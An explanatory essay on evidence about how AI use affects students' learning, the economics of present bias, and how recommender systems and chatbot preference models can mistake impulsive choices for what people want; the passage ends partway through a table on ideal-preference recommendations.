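Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for harm from AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They couldn't see who was using AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A word problem is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were not using AI, the time they spent on both kinds should have followed the same trend.

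The time students spent on word problems and graph problems began to diverge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers analysed 3.2 million learning interactions, adjusting for how long each topic usually takes and for changes that affected every topic in a given quarter. College students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change in the fifth grade. Time on graph problems stayed stable. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the average time on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three, and the researchers suspect that some students who spend only seconds on each problem are pulling the average down.

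The researchers checked whether students had become better at word problems, perhaps because chatbots had taught them well. They looked at a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses, which some students sit under supervision and others alone. The time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6 per cent on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones. Students who had really become quicker should have been quicker on both.

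The evidence about learning comes from the same test. Students usually take it once without supervision, practise on the platform, and then take it again for the score that counts. The software normally adapts its questions to the student, but it chooses one in every 30 without regard to earlier answers. The researchers used only the answers to those questions, including 6,698 from supervised tests. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem on supervised tests fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students were using AI during the test.

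If students used to get 80 per cent of word problems right, their odds of a right answer were 4 to 1. A 25 per cent fall makes the odds 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent right. FutureEd reports a drop from about 80 per cent to about 60 and describes it as a 25 per cent reduction in the odds, but a drop that large would reduce the odds by more than 60 per cent. By the paper's own estimate, the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent, so students who started at 80 per cent might now get anywhere from about 69 per cent to almost 80 per cent right.

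Even a five-point fall could matter to students who have no interest in maths, because a low placement score can delay their degree and add to their fees. But the study cannot show that AI caused the fall. The learning records and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. Placement scores also depend on what students learned at school and how familiar they are with the test.

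Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation they can identify fits the whole pattern, including the opposite changes on supervised and unsupervised tests. But those two changes could have separate causes. If students had become worse at reading, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could still do well at home with a chatbot. This explanation is possible but less likely, because the decline in reading would have to have begun around when ChatGPT appeared.

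### What happened when researchers decided who could use AI?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty with an experiment on nearly a thousand high-school students practising maths in Turkey. One group had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. A second had a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of direct answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

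During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint version scored 127 per cent higher. The researchers then gave everyone an exam without the chatbots. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint group did about as well as the group without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

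The hints prevented the loss and greatly raised practice scores, but they produced no clear gain in the exam. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning for both groups. A student who judged the plain chatbot by those scores would have had good reason to keep using it.

Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury College had a more encouraging result. Students who could use ChatGPT while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay got about 64 per cent of questions right in a test straight afterwards, while students who could not use AI got 56 per cent right. A week later, when nobody could use AI, the figures were about 54 and 50 per cent. The ChatGPT group also got better ratings for their second essays, which they wrote without AI.

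Both later gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Excluding students whom a proctor saw breaking the rules reduces the gain slightly, and excluding those who admitted it roughly halves the gain. No one broke the rules in the second session.

How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered a good deal. The table compares each group of users with the students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations. A minus sign means the group did worse.

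| How students used ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Had it do the work | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Only six or seven students used it this way, and they chose to do so. They may have been less interested in the topic from the start, in which case they would have learned less with or without AI.

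### When does AI help people learn?

Time probably accounts for part of the difference between the ALEKS and Middlebury results. At Middlebury, students with and without AI both used nearly all the time they were allowed. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the task more. At home, a student who saves ten minutes on an essay can stop ten minutes early, as the ALEKS students seem to have done with their word problems.

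Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students that supports this explanation. The AI users who lost marks in exams were mostly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did just as well in the exams.

What students ask the AI to do also matters, but is hard to influence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool and steered some towards using it to learn. In four, the steering raised later test scores. In the fifth, a chatbot designed to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not improve.

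The largest gains come from studies in which a teacher was present. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of experiments on AI and maths learning, and is updated with new ones every two months. By November 2026 it included 37 studies with 6,061 participants. On average, AI raised maths performance by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move a student ranked 50th out of 100 up to about 30th.

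That average covers very different situations. When students used AI in addition to a teacher, the gain was 0.68 standard deviations. It was 0.21 when neither the AI group nor the comparison group had a teacher, and only 0.09 when AI replaced a teacher. The last two estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and only four studies tested AI as a replacement. Gains were also larger in longer programmes. The estimated gain was 0.39 standard deviations for one hour with AI, and each doubling of the time added about 0.14.

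Studies that adapted the AI for teaching reported about the same gains as studies that used it unaltered. This is surprising after the Turkish experiment, where the outcome depended on the hints. One possible explanation is that a good lesson built around an ordinary chatbot can help students learn as much as a chatbot that holds back answers. But the studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the chatbot.

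The overall average may overstate lasting learning. The studies that assigned individual students to AI at random had a smaller average gain, 0.35 standard deviations, and only three of the 37 tested students again after a delay. Earlier attempts to combine such studies have also had serious flaws. Strohmaier and colleagues report that in April 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited analyses of ChatGPT and learning because it contained discrepancies.

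*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with even closer supervision. It tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The pupils were answering maths questions on Eedi, an online platform. Whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a ready-made hint, while others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

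Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM got the first question of the next unit right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The AI's lead over the human tutors could be chance, since the plausible range for the difference runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Its lead over the hints is much less likely to be chance.

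The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with no changes or only tiny ones. When they stepped in, they most often did so to adjust the pace, because pupils were getting tired of the questions. One tutor recalled that LearnLM's messages would explore why an answer was right when the child had already understood it and wanted to go. Without a tutor to notice this, some of those pupils might have given up on the conversation. The pupils also didn't have to seek out help, since the platform provided it as soon as they made a mistake.

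AI does not have to make people learn less, and with a teacher it can help them learn considerably more. Students learn less when they can let the AI do the thinking and stop early. In most of the successful trials, a teacher or researcher had arranged the work so that students kept going. A student alone with a general chatbot has to arrange this themselves, and a choice-based AI will not do it for them unless they ask.

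### Do students think AI is harming them?

Many students believe that using AI harms critical thinking. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American students aged 12 to 29 by RAND, a research organisation. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), 62 per cent used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48 per cent in May. Over the same year, the share who thought that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54 to 67 per cent.

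Students who did not use AI for homework were more likely to think it was bad for them (78 per cent) than students who did (60 per cent). These figures imply that a minority of all students, about 37 per cent, used AI for homework and thought it harmful. Another 30 per cent thought it harmful and did not use it. About 25 per cent used it without thinking it harmful, and the remaining 8 per cent did neither.

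So nearly half of the students who saw a harm were not using AI for homework. Some may have avoided it because of the harm. Others may have had no use for it, or attended a school that banned it, which made it easy to think badly of it. Female students were much more likely than male students to say that AI harms critical thinking (75 per cent against 59) but just as likely to use it, which suggests that worry has little effect on whether students use AI at all.

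Students may also have been thinking of other people. Education Week (2026) describes the answers as concern about students' own thinking, while eSchool News describes them as a belief about how AI affects critical thinking in general. The most common use in the survey, at 38 per cent, was getting a better explanation of an assignment. A student can use AI this way and disapprove of classmates who copy answers without acting against their own beliefs. At Middlebury, most students who described how AI affects learning named both a benefit and a harm, and many said the effect depends on how people use it.

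Other American teenagers do use AI in the way that worries them. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that students know AI can threaten learning. Zimmermann's *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* reports that about 7 in 10 of the 1,017 teenagers in the same survey used AI for schoolwork, and 63 per cent of those used it to get an answer.

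British undergraduates seem less troubled. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 of them in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Of these, 94 per cent had used AI to help with assessed work. About 49 per cent said AI had made their student experience better, and 16 per cent said it had made it worse. A common complaint among the 16 per cent was that AI was damaging their skills, and one wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all."

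The survey also asked what makes students less likely to use AI, and let them choose as many reasons as they liked. Only 20 per cent said they would learn more without it, while 42 per cent cited the risk of being accused of cheating. When asked what makes them more likely to use it, 47 per cent chose improving the quality of their work, 45 per cent chose saving time, and 19 per cent said they learn more with AI.

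Some students were glad to have more time for things other than study, such as friends and hobbies. If they understand what they are giving up, an AI that follows their choices serves them well by saving them an evening.

### Does a worry that changes nothing show a wish to learn?

When students say in a survey that AI harms critical thinking, that shows very little on its own. Saying so takes no effort, and they have heard it many times from teachers and newspapers. They can also believe that AI does harm without minding it, just as someone can believe that driving everywhere makes people unfit without particularly wanting to be fit.

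The surveys may also miss ways that worry changes behaviour. They mostly count whether students use AI, so a worried student who writes a first draft alone and then asks AI for comments would still count as a user. The 20 per cent of British undergraduates who say they hold back from using AI because they would learn more without it are better evidence of a wish to learn, although the survey did not check how much they hold back.

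Competition gives worried students another reason to keep using AI. If classmates use it and get higher marks, a student who stops may learn more and still end up with a worse degree. Several of the British students complained of this, and one said that others were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". Such a student might want everyone to stop but see no point in stopping alone. An AI that learned only from the student's requests would infer that the student didn't care about learning. Asking students to vote on whether their course should have supervised exams would be a better test of what they want, because the rule would also apply to their classmates.

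Others may want to learn and may worry about AI, but still take the answer because the work is unpleasant now and the benefit comes later. This is called present bias, and the surveys did not measure how common it is.

Students who aren't worried may still care, because many may not notice what they lose by taking the answer. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students practised diagnosing virtual patients. Those who had AI support but no feedback from lecturers got the lowest scores and were the most confident. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual gain. So experience can correct people's expectations, at least when a test follows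 soon afterwards, but people who never work without AI don't get such a test.

Rismanchian told FutureEd that, as an international student, he had used ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers, and after several months realised that he was losing the ability to write. He stopped using it for writing, which is much stronger evidence that he wanted to keep the skill than a survey answer would be. He still uses AI to write code.

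## How much of the gap between wishing and doing is present bias?

Present bias means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost anyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour.

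Present bias could explain why people who sincerely want to learn, and plan to, still don't. But people also drop plans because they never cared much about them, or because the course turns out to be poor. How much of the gap present bias explains therefore depends on how strong it is.

### The beta-delta model

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a steady rate. Each extra day of delay multiplies the weight of a cost or benefit by the same number, delta (δ), which is at most 1. Someone with a low delta is very impatient and may never plan to study, but if they do plan to, they won't back out just because the day has arrived.

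Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses a model with a second number, beta (β), which multiplies everything later than now. If u₀ is how good or bad today is, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on, then the value of a plan as seen from today is:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

A person with a beta of 1 has no present bias. If beta is below 1, a day counts for more once it arrives than it did in advance. When people compare two future days, beta applies to both and doesn't affect which they prefer. Once the first day arrives, beta applies only to the second, so their preference can reverse.

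Suppose that beta is 0.7 and delta is 1. An evening of study makes a woman worse off by 10 that day, through tiredness and lost leisure, and better off by 12 the next day. When she plans it in advance, it is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 to her, so she intends to study. On the evening itself, the loss counts in full, but the benefit is still multiplied by 0.7. Studying is now worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6, so she doesn't study. The next morning she can sincerely make the same plan again.

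Present bias stops her from studying only when studying seems worthwhile, but not by a wide margin. In advance, she wants to study if she expects a benefit of more than 10. When the evening comes, she studies only if 0.7 times that benefit is more than 10, which means a benefit above about 14.3. The bias therefore stops her if she expects a benefit between 10 and about 14.3. If she expects 20, she studies despite the bias, and if she expects 8, she never plans to study.

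O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is usually natural to side with the planner, and so to treat the evening on the sofa as a mistake. They acknowledge that this is debatable, because the same person ranks the options differently at different times.

### Do people see it coming?

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *naive* people, who do not expect to be biased when the time comes, from *sophisticated* people, who know they will be. The difference matters most when someone can always act later.

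Suppose that enrolling in a course requires filling in a tedious form, which takes effort worth 10, and that each week of delay loses benefits worth 1. Beta is 0.9, a much milder bias than before. Filling in the form today feels like a loss of 10, while leaving it until next week feels like a loss of 0.9 × (10 + 1) = 9.9. A naive person therefore puts it off, expecting to do it next week, but next week she makes the same choice. After a year she has lost benefits worth 52, over five times the effort of filling in the form. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a tiny bias can severely harm naive people in this way.

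A sophisticated person with the same bias knows that she may put the form off again next week. If she would, putting it off today means a delay of at least two weeks, which feels like a loss of at least 10.8. So she either fills in the form now or delays it by a week at most.

Knowing about one's own present bias can make things worse when the pleasant part comes first and the harm comes later, as when a student gets a finished answer from a chatbot. A naive student, who expects to resist the chatbot all evening, may keep working on the problem. A sophisticated one may expect to give in by midnight, see little point in struggling until then, and ask for the answer at once.

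Most people are probably only partly aware of their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people join Christmas savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics, which makes sense only if they expect to be tempted. But people also repeatedly overestimate how much willpower they will have tomorrow.

### How strong is the bias?

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, measured present bias with tedious work. In a seven-week experiment, 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, copied blurry strings of Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris.

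Participants first divided these tasks between a date one week away and another two weeks away. Under some terms, doing a task on the earlier date saved them half a task later, and under others it saved one and a half. When the earlier date arrived, they divided the tasks again. The researchers picked one decision at random from the two rounds and made participants carry it out. Everyone who completed the work received the same $100 at the end, so their choices affected only when they worked.

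Participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they chose in advance, and 24.1, or 9 per cent fewer, when they chose on the day. Each task took a little under a minute, so they put off about two minutes of work. The drop corresponds to a beta of 0.89. When the same people divided sums of money between dates, their beta was 0.97, which is close to no bias. One likely reason is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, whereas work is unpleasant on the day they do it.

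Participants varied a good deal around the average. About 56 per cent were biased towards the present in their choices about work, but 29 per cent were biased the other way and brought work forward, doing more than they had planned. Present bias can't explain that. Some of them may have made mistakes or had an unexpectedly free afternoon, and similar errors and changes in schedule probably explain some of the cases that look like present bias.

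*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of beta from experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. Beta was close to 1 for money, which means little or no present bias, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work. Researchers who find no bias may be less likely to report their results, so Imai and colleagues also tried several corrections for missing results. Most gave a beta of 0.90 to 0.93 for work, but one gave a figure so close to 1 that there might be no bias.

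*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. Beta was 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else. The bias was weakest for money, stronger for work, and strongest for other rewards, such as things people consume. A student choosing between homework and a video is weighing unpleasant work against immediate pleasure, so the relevant beta may be between 0.75 and 0.9.

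The table applies these figures to someone deciding whether to attend a class that costs them 10 on the day. They planned to go because they expected a benefit of more than 10, but on the day they go only if they expect more than the amount in the last column.

| Source | What people chose about | Beta | Benefit needed on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | 0.97 | 10.3 |
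| Augenblick and colleagues | Tedious work | 0.89 | 11.3 |
| Imai and colleagues | Tedious work | 0.88 to 0.91 | 11.0 to 11.4 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.94 | 10.7 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Everything except money | 0.75 | 13.3 |

Laboratory experiments may underestimate or overestimate present bias in everyday life. Reddinger (2025) suspected that they underestimate it because they usually pick one of many decisions at random to carry out. A participant choosing how much to work today knows that the choice probably won't count, so may feel less tempted. In Reddinger's experiment, people divided 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, and their bias was far greater when they knew that their choice would take effect. A student deciding whether to stay on the sofa also knows that the choice will take effect.

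Augenblick and colleagues also suggest that their participants were probably more patient than most people, since they were willing to work for seven weeks before being paid. On the other hand, copying Greek letters is pointless, whereas a good class can be enjoyable from the first evening, so present bias would give people less reason to put it off.

Timing within the day may matter too. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which a delay of only a few hours made present bias much weaker. If that holds for classes, someone deciding at lunchtime whether to attend that evening will choose almost as they would if planning well ahead.

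### What happens at gyms and on phones?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for people who pay for something and then don't use it. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over their membership, they spent about $600 more than they needed to.

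At $10 a visit, a $70 monthly fee saves money only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. If members chose the flat fee to save money, they made at most about 60 per cent of the visits they expected to make. Naive present bias would produce this pattern, because members would plan visits without foreseeing that they would be less willing to go when the day came.

Members who paid month by month were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a full year, although they could leave at any time. Cancelling is a small, tedious task that people can always put off until next week, like the enrolment form, so present bias can keep them paying for a gym as well as stop them from going.

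Other explanations are possible. Some members may have chosen the flat fee to make themselves go more often by removing the cost of each visit. Others may have overestimated their free time rather than their willpower. Experimenters have compared present bias with optimism by telling people about their own past choices at work. The results ruled out present bias as the only reason people depart from their plans, but were consistent with optimism.

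Whatever the reason, these members wanted to exercise and did so about once a week. The Californian students used their free tutoring much less, and most never logged on.

Social media is a test of the opposite kind, because using it is pleasant now and any harm comes later. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that many people say they spend more time on it than they would like. In its field experiment, giving participants a way to limit their own future screen time substantially reduced their phone use. People who didn't want to cut down would have had no reason to set binding limits.

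Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They also found that people are only partly aware of these problems and pay too little attention to how today's use forms a habit. The 31 per cent comes from fitting a model to the results of their experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions. If it is roughly right, people who spend two hours a day on social media would spend about 37 minutes less without self-control problems. Some of that time might go to learning Spanish, but most people have many other ways to use it.

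### Do people want to be held to their plans?

A *commitment device* is an arrangement people make to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Laibson gives the example of an academic who agrees to give a seminar so that she will have to write the paper. Someone who never expects to be tempted gains nothing from giving up options. Asking for such restrictions therefore seems to show that people want to improve and know they will otherwise fail.

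In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) describe a savings account they designed for a bank in the Philippines, which restricted customers' access to their own money. They offered it to 710 existing or former customers, chosen at random, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. The researchers had earlier asked people to choose between imaginary sums of money at different dates. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as the theory of present bias predicts.

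A take-up of 28 per cent is substantial for an account whose distinguishing feature is that customers can't freely withdraw their money. But most customers turned it down, and locking up savings takes much less continuing effort than attending a class.

In the fourth week of an experiment on effort, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether the decision they had to carry out would probably be one they made in advance or one they made on the day. When this choice was free of charge, 59 per cent preferred to be bound by their advance decisions. These participants tended to have more reason to bind themselves, as they had earlier put off 3.6 tasks on average when the day came, compared with 0.9 for everyone else.

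Hardly anyone would pay to commit, though. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent chose to stay flexible. When participants were offered 25 cents to commit, 90 per cent did. Augenblick and colleagues are wary of reading much into this, because their method may not have been suited to such small sums and it is unclear how much the commitment was worth. Without it, most people would have put off only a few minutes of work. Still, if most people will give up commitment to save 25 cents, their wish for it is weak evidence that they badly want someone to hold them to their plans.

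People who do commit may choose their commitments badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which people on low incomes could open an account that required regular deposits, setting their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Savings rose a good deal on average, but 55 per cent of customers broke their plan and lost money. They may have known they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. J-PAL (2021), a research centre on poverty, reviewed 12 randomised trials of such savings products and concluded that no one design suits everyone.

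A more serious problem is that people may choose commitment for reasons unrelated to self-control. In a field experiment on gym attendance, researchers offered people contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often, and some people chose both. Someone who struggles to get to the gym has no reason to want a contract that penalises going. The researchers concluded that people take up such contracts partly for reasons other than awareness of present bias.

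Some participants may have misjudged what a contract was worth, or assumed that anything a researcher offered was good for them. If so, the number who chose a contract to exercise more overstates how many want help with self-control. The same could be true of the Philippine savings accounts, because customers were offered only one product, and we can't tell from that how many would also have accepted one that made no sense for them.

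At Berkeley, the people who chose commitment were also those who had put off the most work, which confusion alone would not explain. So some demand for commitment seems to come from people who know their weaknesses, even if the raw numbers are too high.

Refusing a commitment contract is also hard to interpret. The researchers in the gym experiment showed that, in the standard model, someone with present bias should not want one if they are even moderately uncertain how hard it will be to follow through. A person might sincerely want to exercise three times a week and know that they are lazy, but still refuse to risk a penalty in a week when they could have flu or a sick child. Low demand for commitment contracts therefore does not show that people are content with how they behave.

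Laibson argued that by making savings easier to reach, banks may have removed restrictions that had helped people save. Homework may have lost a similar restriction. A student stuck on a problem at ten in the evening once had little choice but to work through it, because nobody was available to do it for her. Now a chatbot can do it, so she has to choose to work through it herself. A study mode that withholds answers restores some of that restriction, but not much if she can turn it off with a click.

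### How much low take-up can the bias explain?

The model allows a rough calculation for a single class. Suppose that attending costs everyone 10, and that the benefits people expect are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Half of the people will plan to go. With a beta of 0.9, about 11 per cent of those who planned to go will stay at home because of present bias. With a beta of 0.75, the figure is 33 per cent.

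The even spread is only an assumption, and the answer depends on it. If most people think the class is barely worth their time, present bias will stop far more of them from going. A dull course could lose nearly everyone who signed up, even though they all sincerely planned to attend. If the course were then made better or easier, more people would plan to go, and a larger share of those people would attend.

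A long course also gives people many chances to give in to present bias. Someone who attends most evenings but skips class when she is tired may miss two or three classes out of twenty. In a subject like statistics, where each class builds on the last, missing one makes the next harder to follow and more tempting to skip. This could help explain why about 85 per cent of the people who intended to finish a free online course did not. But present bias could account for most of these dropouts only if it were much stronger than the laboratory estimates or its effects built up a great deal. Many people probably found the course worth less to them than they had hoped.

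People who keep putting off enrolment are a separate case, because even a mild present bias can delay them indefinitely if they don't foresee that they will keep procrastinating. A deadline should get many of them to enrol, since waiting any longer would then mean losing the whole benefit. The late rush to use Singapore's training credit fits this well, but most eligible people still let the credit lapse. Some may have left it too late to find a course. For most of the others, having no use for the courses on offer is a more convincing explanation than procrastination.

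The Californian tutoring trial points to a similar conclusion. A parent who asks tonight whether the homework is done gives a student with present bias an immediate reason to study. Yet most students did not use the tutoring even when the researchers wrote to their parents as well as to them. Stronger pressure might have brought in more students, so the trial does not set an upper limit on how much of the gap present bias explains.

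Present bias also explains little about people who never say they want the improvement, such as the many adults who told the OECD that they had not wanted any training for work. Saying that they would have liked a course takes no effort, so they were not put off by any immediate effort. Some may have stopped wanting training after years of failing to act on the wish, but the simpler explanation is that most did not want the training available.

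Present bias probably accounts for a minority of low take-up, perhaps a tenth to a third of it among people who want to learn and plan to. It could account for more when there is no deadline or when the offer seems barely worthwhile. The estimates are too uncertain, and real offers too varied, to give a narrower range.

Higher education also suggests that present bias is not the main obstacle. University students presumably have about as much of it as everyone else, yet they study for years. In the model, a large enough benefit outweighs the bias at any ordinary value of beta, and deadlines help too. People who turn down a course because they expect little from it may doubt that it works, have better uses for the time, or not care about the subject. The model does not distinguish between these reasons, because each makes the course seem less worthwhile even to someone with no present bias.

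## What happens when an AI learns what people want from what they choose?

People's choices shape what an AI does in two main ways. One is through recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or articles to show someone next. A recommender system predicts how each person will respond to each item and puts the most promising items first. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explains that such systems treat a response as a sign that the user wants to see the item.

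Chatbots learn from people's ratings of their replies. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings and use it to score the chatbot's replies during training. Developers now also train chatbots on written descriptions of how they should behave, but human ratings remain central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Most of these ratings capture what people like in the short term, before they can know whether a reply did them any good.

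### What would an AI conclude from a skipped evening?

The woman from the last section gives any later benefit only 70 per cent of its weight. If the burden of an evening's study is 10, she plans to study whenever she expects a benefit of more than 10, but on the evening itself she studies only if she expects more than 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3.

Suppose an AI observes her evenings for a year and assumes she always does what she wants. It finds that she studies when the benefit is 15 but watches videos when it is 14. One explanation is that she discounts learning by 30 per cent, so that a benefit of 14.3 tomorrow is worth only 10 to her today. The AI therefore offers her videos on an evening when studying would bring her 12, following her impulse to watch them rather than her earlier plan to study.

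The mistake grows if the AI assumes she discounts benefits by 30 per cent for every day of waiting. She gives a benefit a week away 70 per cent of its full weight, the same as one that arrives tomorrow, but the AI will give it only about 8 per cent and conclude that she hardly cares about next week's exam.

The AI can't detect the error just from how she spends her evenings, because she would make exactly the same choices if she had no present bias but disliked studying more, at 14.3 per evening. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that preferring the simplest explanation, the rule known as Occam's razor, is not enough to solve this problem.

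### When does more engagement mean less benefit?

Even a platform that cares only about its users can make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

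Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
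- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

At first, system 2 is interested and gains v − W from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. The averages for a whole visit are therefore:

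benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The table gives some results when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

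Two of these kinds of content each keep the user for five items, but one gives a benefit of 1 and the other a benefit of 10. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits grow longer until they no longer benefit the user, who then stops using the platform.

The model assumes that users know how much time a visit will waste, so they quit at that point. Naive people, who don't expect to give in to temptation, would presumably keep coming back even when visits left them worse off.

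Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that keeps users longest is not the content that benefits them most, it must be more moreish, or hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item, or both. An example of the second fault is a long series of instructional videos that explains what a single short one could have. For the same reason, developers who judged an AI tutor by the length of its lessons could end up with one that teaches slowly.

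Engagement is a good guide to what people want when no content strongly tempts them to keep consuming it and all of it is about equally valuable. Some content is both tempting and valuable, so the least tempting option is not always the best one for the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to suggest several ways for a platform to find out what its content is like. It could ask users how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stay. It could add breaks, because someone who is still interested will carry on afterward, while someone kept there only by system 1 is likely to leave. It could also check whether longer visits go along with fewer visitors. They did not test these ideas on real users.

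### What do people choose when a recommender follows their ideals?

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people actually want and another for what they would ideally want. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they "ideally" wanted to. They then trained models on these answers to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

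In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and then received a recommendation for one of the other ten. One group got the article they would actually most want to read, a second got the one they would ideally most want to read, and a third got a random one. The table compares the first two groups, counting only the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

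| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52 per cent | 40 per cent |
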